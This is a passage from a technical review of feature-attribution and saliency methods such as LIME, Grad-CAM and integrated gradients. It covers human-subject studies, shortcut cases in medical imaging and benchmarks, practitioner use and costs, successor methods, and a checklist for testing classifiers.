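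They also tested two other tasks. One used a network that tells apart kinds of leaves that non-experts find hard to distinguish. The other used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. All the tasks had two possible labels. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over three rounds of study and testing:

| Map shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
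|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that doesn't use the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The first column is much better evidence that explanations can reveal a background shortcut than the 2016 study was. The people who saw no maps had studied the same pictures, and looking at an irrelevant heatmap didn't help. Grad-CAM, whose broad regions could easily cover a patch of snow, raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

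On ImageNet, none of the maps gave a clear improvement, and people who saw Grad-CAM maps scored six points lower than people with no maps. With about 30 people per group, a difference of a few points may be chance, but the results show no sign of the benefit seen on the other two tasks. Maps probably helped with the husky classifier because it follows one simple rule, which a person can learn from a few maps and apply to any new picture. The ImageNet errors probably have many causes, so a map of one error is little help in understanding the next.

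### Deciding whether to accept a label

Some earlier experiments, including one by Alqaraawi and colleagues in 2020, tested whether saliency maps help people understand a network. In practice, a user often has one picture and one label, and must decide whether the label is right. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the maps help with this decision by asking 320 members of the public to accept or reject labels from ResNet-34, a convolutional network that labels 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

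All the users saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. Others saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the main object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training pictures with the same label. The table shows the share of correct decisions:

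| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that doesn't use the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

None of the heatmaps made a significant difference on ImageNet. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar pictures made people significantly worse.

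In the full set of pictures, a third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers caused by altering the pictures almost imperceptibly. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time. Every group in the dog experiment did worse, so people accepted far too many wrong labels. For the altered dog pictures, adding a heatmap or similar pictures to the confidence score tended to make users agree with the wrong label more often. The heatmaps usually marked a broad part of the dog's body, which looks like a reasonable basis for naming almost any breed.

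Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, report the same tendency in a study of Grad-CAM and three other methods with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and weren't distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asks people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. This is a fair criticism of the ratings, but it matters less for whether people picked out the correct predictions.

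A rise in users' accuracy can conceal over-reliance on the model. Suppose a model gives 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and a user rejects 20 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The user's decisions are correct in 65 + 10 = 75 cases. If an explanation makes the user accept half of the answers they would have rejected, they reject only 10 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and are correct in 75 + 5 = 80 cases. Their accuracy rises by five points, but they now accept 10 wrong answers instead of 5. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in a 2020 study of text tasks, where explanations improved joint accuracy because people accepted more of the model's answers, right or wrong.

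### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the explanations with. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary ImageNet photographs, with easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. An automatic rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 55% was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. People with heatmaps did about eight points better than the automatic rule, but only about four points better than people without them. Even those four points may have little to do with explaining the network, because the heatmap that didn't use the classifier also beat the automatic rule by at least six points. Perhaps any map that marks the main object makes people look at it more carefully.

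What people already know also matters. The crowd workers could tell that a header word has nothing to do with religion, and anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf. A bright patch on a dog's head is useful only to someone who knows how that breed's head differs from those of similar breeds. Knowing how the explanation method works doesn't seem to fill this gap. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar training pictures were right 77% of the time. (With so few people, the exact difference means little.)

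Non-experts did benefit from maps in the leaf experiment, but they had only two kinds of leaf to tell apart and could learn where the network looked from a series of examples. The users in the dog experiment had five practice questions and labels from 120 breeds, so they had little chance to learn what a highlighted region meant.

The dog task was also hard because a standard map doesn't address the question the user has to settle. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that such a map explains why the network chose husky, while users often want to know why it chose husky and not shih-tzu. Fur might be good evidence for telling those breeds apart but irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. They adapt Grad-CAM and other methods to explain the difference between two classes' scores. They test the maps on vision transformers and newer convolutional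 networks by measuring how masking changes the networks' probabilities, but they don't test how well people perform with the maps. Repeating the dog experiment with these maps would show whether they help people catch a wrong breed or just give them another reason to accept it.

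## Case reports from medical imaging and other real classifiers

The wolf classifier's makers set it up to rely on snow. Attribution methods have also exposed faults that nobody planted, in classifiers for standard benchmarks and for medical diagnosis. These cases prove that a method can find such faults, but they don't show how often it misses them, because undetected faults aren't reported.

### A tag on photographs of horses

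Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with objects from 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarizing small patches of a picture. Both recognized horses well. They explained the classifiers' predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the model and divides the whole score among the pixels.

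The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the source of the photograph. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag.

The heatmap suggested where to edit, and two edits proved that the older classifier used the tag. Cutting out the tag weakened that classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

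Finding the tag also took some luck. Someone who checks five random horse pictures has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of seeing none with a tag, however faithful the maps are. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore built a tool called SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and groups similar heatmaps, so a person only has to look at the groups. For horses, it separated pictures classified based on the horse and rider, on hurdles and other signs of riding, and on the tag.

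SpRAy also uncovered a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. Preprocessing had padded the pictures to make them square, and the network was identifying aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the borders. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. In a rare recorded miss, the researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, although they were experts looking for exactly this kind of fault. SpRAy worked from heatmaps too, so the evidence was probably there.

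### COVID-19 detectors that used markings and positioning

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors from similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The 408 positive X-rays came from published figures and various websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

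The first sign of trouble came when the researchers tested the networks on X-rays from Spain and predictive performance fell by half. They then looked for the cause with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

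To check these suspicions, the team edited the X-rays and recorded the change in the log odds of COVID-19. The last column converts this into a change in the odds:

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Put the side marker of a negative X-ray on a positive one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Put the side marker of a positive X-ray on a negative one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million |
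| Move the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 |

For each edit, they made 1,000 control edits with random patches of the same size. Their p-value formula implies that at most four of the 1,000 controls had a larger effect. The figures come from individual examples, so they show that a marker can change the output enormously, but not how much it changes the output on average.

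DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the markers and borders but also the lungs, so the data did contain real signs of disease that a detector could have learned.

Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The test on Spanish X-rays revealed a problem but not its cause. It could also have missed part of the problem, because patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays in both collections, so a network could use that shortcut in either. The maps suggested specific causes, and the edits tested them.

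Some shortcuts in this kind of data would be hard to see in any heatmap. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect a single kind of shortcut, which its authors applied to several collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In one public collection, COVIDx, the positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast, which, like a sepia tone, have no specific location for a map to mark. (A given classifier may or may not use them.)

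### Maps compared with radiologists' marks

Case reports don't give a success rate, but a benchmark can at least measure how often a map marks the same place as a doctor. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and other radiologists did the same independently, which gave a human score to compare the maps with.

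The study used two measures. The first, overlap, is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The second, the hit rate, is the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can give conflicting results. For example, one map of fluid around the lungs had an overlap of just 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval: 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% worse (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Small or irregular findings were generally hard to locate, partly because each cell of the Grad-CAM map covers about 140 by 140 pixels of a typical X-ray. But Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings,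 partial lung collapse and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, included a much less flattering comparison. They averaged all the radiologists' marks in the training and validation data and used the result as the "map" for every patient. They scored it and eight saliency methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every abnormal pixel ranks above every normal one:

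| Map | Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average mark for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over regions of the image, was the only method that clearly beat the average mark. The other methods' failure to do so is the worst result for anyone who wants to use a heatmap to find a lesion, because the average mark contains no information about the patient. SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located pneumonia better when the network's weights were random than when the network was trained.

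The maps also changed when the researchers retrained the network. They trained two copies of Inception v3 and compared the copies' maps of the same X-rays using structural similarity (SSIM). SmoothGrad scored 0.18 on pneumothorax and 0.27 on pneumonia. XRAI was the most repeatable saliency method, at 0.64 and 0.84, and the locating networks scored 0.98 and 0.80. The 0.98 may be inflated, since a pneumothorax is often small and two mostly empty pictures get a high SSIM score. As with the retrained text classifiers, both maps may be correct, but a hospital that updates its software could see quite different maps for the same patients.

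None of the eight methods passed all of Arun's tests. XRAI was the best at locating abnormalities and the most repeatable, but it failed the weight-randomization test on both datasets, so some of its repeatability may come from the X-ray rather than the network. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on an evaluation against four criteria, using X-rays of the arm and shoulder.

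Some evidence is more favorable to saliency maps. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, the saliency maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. This makes the maps plausible, but they may not be faithful to how the classifier reached its output.

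The gap in localization persists in newer work. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on 520 findings from the CheXpert benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The transformer's low rate may be due more to Grad-CAM than to transformers themselves, as the researchers didn't test any method designed for them.

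### A bad map or a bad model

All these localization scores are hard to interpret. If a map misses the lesion, the method may have failed to show what the network used, or it may have correctly shown that the network used something else. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell which happened in their own results.

In their results, the network recognized support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well. It ranked an X-ray with a device above one without it 97% of the time, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for these devices was only 36%. The low hit rate could mean that the network detected the tubes but the map was too coarse to locate them. It could also mean that the network had learned to associate tubes with X-rays taken at the bedside, since those usually show very sick patients, who usually have tubes.

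Covering the lesion and measuring the score again can separate these explanations:

| The network uses | The map is | The map marks | Score after covering the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion | Faithful | The lesion | Falls |
| The lesion | Unfaithful | Possibly something else | Falls |
| A side marker | Faithful | The marker | Hardly changes |
| A side marker | Unfaithful | Possibly the lesion | Hardly changes |

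Saporta and colleagues call the second row the nightmare scenario, because a hospital might reject a good network. The last row seems worse for patients, since the hospital would accept a bad network because of a reassuring map. That map would also score well on a localization benchmark.

The test isn't perfect, because a grey rectangle is itself an unusual input. Random patches of the same size help to control for this, as in DeGrave's experiments. Planted shortcuts avoid the problem by fixing what the network must use, but the network tested is then not the one a hospital wants to check. Comparing two methods on different networks doesn't help. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network for 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none marked the core of the lesion.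 The paper favours the attention maps of its own transformer, but those explain a different network, which may have relied more on the lesions.

A saliency map can look focused without being faithful to the model. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how well a chest X-ray network could classify images when it saw only the parts that each method ranked highest. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than the 0.683 for a random mask. The paper advises caution about the measure, partly because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused. Caution is reasonable given the problems with insertion tests, but the maps' appearance is not a good reason for it.

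Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran the covering test on newer medical models that answer written questions about X-rays. They greyed out one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They then compared the result with the model's attention map, which shows how strongly it draws on each patch when it is about to answer. The table gives the share of each that fell inside the box where radiologists had marked the finding:

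| Model | Effect of covering patches | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.5% | 6.6% |

MedGemma's attention map understated how much the model depended on the region radiologists had boxed, while the maps for LLaVA-RAD and Qwen overstated it. LLaVA-RAD hardly used the X-ray, since its answers matched those it gave from the text alone 99.1% of the time. Ranking the models by how well their attention maps matched the radiologists' boxes would have put Qwen first, although covering the boxed region affected MedGemma far more.

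For MedGemma, integrated gradients, like attention, correlated negatively with the size of the covering effect (−0.28). On a second dataset, however, the correlations for attention were slightly positive, at about 0.06, so it is safer to conclude that the maps are uninformative than that they are systematically reversed. Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers as controls. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' masks better than shuffled maps did, which shows that the maps can locate findings but not that they mark what the classifiers use.

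### Whether a map warns of a wrong prediction

Vendors and researchers often present heatmaps as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor will distrust a prediction if the map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested an automatic version of this check at the training hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their networks flagged were false alarms, so the check had many errors to detect.

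They summarized each map by its enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If 90% of the attribution falls in a chest that covers 56% of the image, $E$ is about 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1. The table shows how often a correct flag scored higher than a false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

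| Signal | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, Grad-CAM enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional network, LIME enrichment | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |
| Convolutional network, its own confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, Grad-CAM enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

The network's confidence, measured as how far its output exceeded the threshold for a flag, was a modest but much better signal. Adding Grad-CAM enrichment to a confidence-based detector tuned at the training hospital never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's detector worse by 0.023. After adjusting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more false alarms at the training hospital, so the detector treated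 such maps as a sign of a false alarm. In Hanoi they were associated with fewer false alarms, and the researchers think much of this reversal came from a different mix of findings.

For this convolutional network, there is also a mathematical reason not to expect an independent check. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, its map is proportional to a map $M_c$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) = Z\,(S_c - b_c)$$

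where $Z$ is the number of cells, $S_c$ is the logit and $b_c$ is a constant. The map only shows how the evidence behind the score is spread over the image. When the network is confidently wrong, it has found strong evidence somewhere, and in these X-rays that was usually in the chest, just as it was for correct flags.

Enrichment is a crude summary, though. A map that highlights the healthy lung gets the same score as one that highlights the diseased lung, because both are inside the chest. A radiologist might notice the difference and reject the flag, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists would use the maps.

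## Why practitioners start with these methods and how they use them

Inside companies, the main users of explanations are the engineers who build the models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They found that in most cases, explanations helped engineers debug a model and didn't reach the people affected by its decisions. Debugging suits these methods because an engineer can edit an input, query the model again and see whether the explanation was right, which a patient or loan applicant usually can't do.

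### How data scientists read explanations

Even people with technical training can misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse explanation tools. They observed 11 data scientists using the tools and surveyed another 197, and few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. The tools were SHAP and a type of model designed to be readable, so the study didn't test LIME or saliency maps. But SHAP's bar charts look much like LIME's, and there is no obvious reason people would read LIME's more carefully.

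Different methods often give conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and most had run into this problem. The paper also compares six methods, including LIME, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One of its measures is the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common. For "not good film", LIME's default settings rank "not" and "film" highest, while deleting one word at a time ranks "not" and "good" highest, so the two explanations share one of their top two words, or 50%. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction in the 2022 study was below 0.5.

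When Krishna's team asked data scientists to choose between conflicting explanations, many relied on rules of thumb, such as favouring a method they knew or an explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible, so it would count against a correct explanation that highlighted a seemingly irrelevant word such as "Posting".

Sarpong and Commey suggest a better procedure:

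1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the logit, and use the same features, such as whole words.
2. Compare their baselines and the ways they remove features.
3. Rerun each method with more copies or steps to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if these checks don't account for the difference.

Even then, both explanations may be correct.

All three studies of data scientists predate the spread of large language models, so they may not describe current habits well. LIME is at least still familiar to researchers. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that cited the original LIME paper by January 2025. Some of those papers criticize LIME, and the count doesn't measure how many companies use it.

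### What makes the methods convenient

Neither LIME nor a saliency map requires retraining, so a team can explain the classifier it already uses. This is an advantage over methods that train a new network to get cleaner maps, since that network can be much less accurate.

LIME needs only a model's output scores, so a team can replace a random forest with BERT and keep the same explanation code. LIME doesn't work with a chat service that returns only text, because there are no scores to fit. Gradient methods don't work on the many commercial services that hide the network's internals.

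Ready-made libraries make LIME and saliency maps quick to try. Knab and colleagues point out that LIME's built-in displays for text and tables need little modification. But libraries also set defaults for the kernel width, the baseline and sometimes the class to explain, and users who accept them may not know that these settings affect the result.

Cost is a good reason to start with a plain gradient, but not with LIME. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, or up to twice as much if the software also computes derivatives for the weights. With common settings, the costs compare roughly as follows:

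| Method | Runs of the model | Computation, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2–3 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100–150 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100–150 |
| LIME for images | 1,000 forward | 1,000 |
| LIME for text | 5,000 forward | 5,000 |

If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, a plain gradient takes 20 to 30 milliseconds. LIME for text takes 50 seconds if the model processes the altered copies of the text one at a time, though software usually processes many together.

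Actual running times can reverse the order. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, timed explanations of two classifiers of news articles. They used about 1,000 copies for LIME and typically 32 to 50 steps for integrated gradients:

| Method | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 seconds | 24.3 seconds |
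| LIME | 0.74 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

An LSTM processes words in order, so each backward pass must go through up to 750 positions one at a time. This probably explains why integrated gradients was so slow, while LIME could process its copies in batches. A single gradient would take 0.5 to 0.8 seconds (24.3 seconds divided by the number of steps), which is still faster than LIME. The speed advantage of gradients depends on the network and on how many gradients the method needs.

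### Whether anyone can read the output

A list of highlighted words is easy to read only if the software draws the words correctly. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) examined LIME and SHAP plots for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are read from right to left. The attribution values were correct, but Matplotlib, the library that draws the plots, put the letters in the wrong order. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, it also separated letters that should be joined.

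Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as plot labels and read them back with text-recognition software. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-letter corrections needed to recover the word, divided by its length. If the software reads "film" as "mlif", all four letters need correcting and the rate is 1. They tested the default display and a common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting, in two versions of Matplotlib:

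| Language | Default, version 3.10.8 | Workaround, version 3.10.8 | Default, version 3.11.0 | Workaround, version 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The new version of Matplotlib, released in June 2026, largely fixes the default display but breaks the workaround, because it reorders letters that the workaround has already reordered. It gives no error message, so a team could update and start producing unreadable explanations without noticing. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu come mostly from the text-recognition software, which makes similar mistakes on correctly drawn words.

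Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the labels correctly in both versions, but the plots still run from left to right. They didn't test the plots with readers, so their results show that the words are recoverable but not that people understand the explanations. Kaur's results suggest that correct labels wouldn't be enough to ensure that understanding.

### Three recent uses

One recent system uses LIME's output mainly as input to another program. Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2026), in *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, built a tool that detects offensive comments on programming sites and suggests politer versions. LIME makes 500 copies of a comment and returns the five words that contribute most to the "offensive" label. The tool rescales their coefficients so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. It then masks every word above 0.5, and a language model fills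 the gaps.

For the comment "you and your stupid java answer", the results were:

| Word | LIME coefficient | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.247 | 1 |
| your | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| you | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| answer | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| java | 0.001 | 0 |

The tool masks only "stupid", which is clearly right here. But the rescaling discards the absolute size of the coefficients. If the highest were only 0.02, that word would still get a 1 and the tool would mask it. In a comment with two insults, at 0.40 and 0.15, and a lowest coefficient of 0, the weaker insult would get 0.375 and stay unmasked. The tool also searches for known offensive patterns, which should catch many of these cases.

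Using 500 copies, a tenth of the default, is reasonable for such short texts. A comment with six different words has only 63 possible sets of words to delete, so 500 copies cover most of them many times. A comment near the tool's limit of 250 characters may contain 40 words, and its sampling error would be about three times as large with 500 copies as with 5,000. The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold by trial and error and leave a systematic test to future work.

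Their study with 30 users can't show whether LIME helped. 98% of participants found the tool helpful, but they rated the whole system, and nobody used a version without LIME. LIME also can't reveal offensive comments that the classifier misses, because the tool explains only the comments it flags. When Cheriyan and colleagues applied the Stack Overflow classifier to comments from GitHub, it found only 14% of the highly offensive ones.

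Ahmed and Syfullah's tests of their sign-language classifier are an example of more careful practice. On 200 test images, they blurred pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM and got a deletion area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order. The insertion area was 0.888 for the Grad-CAM order and 0.605 for a random order. They also randomized the classifier's output layers and the last of its four main stages, and the maps became almost uniform. This result is encouraging, though the test was less thorough than randomizing the whole network.

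But the researchers' most informative test of the classifier, which didn't use a map, was to retrain it without six of the 36 signers and test it on those six. Accuracy fell to 85.18%, from 96.37% when photographs of the same people appeared in both the training and test sets. They attribute the gap to the classifier recognizing familiar signers. The maps they show all highlight the hand, but the maps would do so whether the network had learned the sign or the look of a particular person's hand.

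The fake-news classifiers have a similar problem. In their training data, every real article came from Reuters and every fake one came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A network could do well by recognizing Reuters' house style, and a test set drawn from the same collection wouldn't expose this. Siwek and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients mainly by deletion scores, which measure how strongly the output depends on certain words but not whether those words relate to truth. Running the classifiers on real articles from other publishers would test whether they rely on Reuters' style.

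### Are they stopgaps until better methods mature?

The leading candidates to replace LIME and saliency maps are mostly used to answer different questions, or they apply LIME's approach to a new kind of model. Some people defend LIME and saliency maps as temporary tools until interpretability research produces something better, which makes sense if a successor can be used to answer the same question more reliably.

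Concept-based tests can detect features that have no specific location. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known one, TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, the user collects pictures with stripes and random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network, which gives a direction $v$ that stands for "more striped". The score is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations $h$ slightly in that direction raises the zebra logit:

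$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{\text{zebra pictures with } \nabla_h S_{\text{zebra}} \cdot v > 0\}}{\#\{\text{zebra pictures}\}}$$

If the logit rises for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. The user repeats the test with random pictures in place of the striped ones to check that the result isn't due to chance. The method could test for a sepia tone, which LIME can't remove patch by patch. But the user needs example pictures, access to the network's activations and a particular shortcut to test for, so the method is a better substitute for LIME when confirming a shortcut than when discovering one.

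Kim's team tested TCAV in an experiment with a known answer. They trained networks on pictures with written captions and varied how often the captions were correct, so they could measure whether each network relied on the caption or the picture. TCAV's scores closely tracked this reliance. People who saw saliency maps correctly identified whether the caption or the picture was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence for TCAV on a concept the researchers chose themselves.

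Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without having to name them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Smaller models need far less, but the user still has to train and interpret a new network before explaining a single prediction.

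The evidence for sparse autoencoder features is mixed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict professions from biographies in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. People reviewed the features it used and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the job, and removing these made the classifier rely much less on gender. The method therefore worked on a planted shortcut, and the reviewers didn't need examples without the shortcut. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features from random networks could get interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. As with guided backpropagation, an output that makes sense to people isn't evidence that the model learned it.

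Attribution methods for language models resemble LIME more closely. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), identifies which sentences in a supplied document led a language model to write a given answer. It repeatedly removes random sentences, records the probability of the original answer, and fits a sparse linear model to the log odds of that probability. It can work with only 32 altered documents because it assumes that few sentences matter. Each run of the language model takes much more computation than a query to a small classifier, but the language model only has to score the original answer, not write a new one.

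*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, which also handles models that return only text. MExGen turns each output into a number, for example by measuring how similar it is to the original output. To save queries, it scores large units such as sentences first, then smaller units within the most important ones. For a document with 30 sentences of 20 words each, it could score the 30 sentences and then the 40 words in the top two, a total of 70 units instead of 600. However, an important word in a low-ranked sentence never gets its own score.

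Both papers evaluate their explanations by removing highly ranked parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. The evidence for LIME is much the same, and the same doubts about altered inputs apply. Removing a whole sentence is better than deleting random words because it usually leaves readable text. Even so, Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem.

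None of these methods is clearly better validated than LIME or gradients for explaining an ordinary classifier. Refining the old methods also won't remove some of their limits. For example, one number per word can't fully describe a model in which words interact, however well that number is computed. It therefore seems more accurate to treat LIME and saliency maps as quick ways to generate suspicions about a model than as early versions of a complete explanation. They will remain useful for this even if better methods appear.

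### A short routine of checks

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It includes the class score, the features, the baseline, the random seeds, the result of a randomization test, and a measure of faithfulness or stability. For someone debugging a classifier, a shorter routine covers the main risks:

1. Run LIME with at least five random seeds. If an important word drops out of the list or changes sign, use more copies. Do the same for SmoothGrad.
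2. Look up LIME's fit score ($R^2$) and the surrogate's prediction for the original text. If either shows a poor fit, don't interpret the coefficients.
3. Refit the surrogate with several kernel widths, such as 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and distrust any word whose sign changes. For integrated gradients, try several baselines instead.
4. Compare the explanation with one from a copy of the network whose weights are all random. Keep the signs and use the same colour scale. If the two look alike, the explanation says little about what the network learned. This check isn't possible for a service that returns only scores.
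5. Test the suspected feature directly. Remove it from inputs that contain it, add it to inputs that don't, and compare the change in the scores with the effect of similar edits to irrelevant features.

The last check is the most important and can also take relatively few queries. Five runs of LIME on one text take 25,000 queries. Trying other kernel widths takes no more if the user saves the copies and their scores, because the width affects only the weights. Testing a suspected word in 200 texts takes 600 queries, because the model must score each original, a copy with the word changed and a copy with a control edit. Someone who already suspects a word can therefore start with the direct test and skip LIME.

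Explanations that raise no suspicion are only weak evidence that the classifier has no shortcuts. A model's owner can make them look harmless, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on them alone. Testing on data from a new source, such as unfamiliar signers or another hospital, can expose a problem that none of the maps showed.
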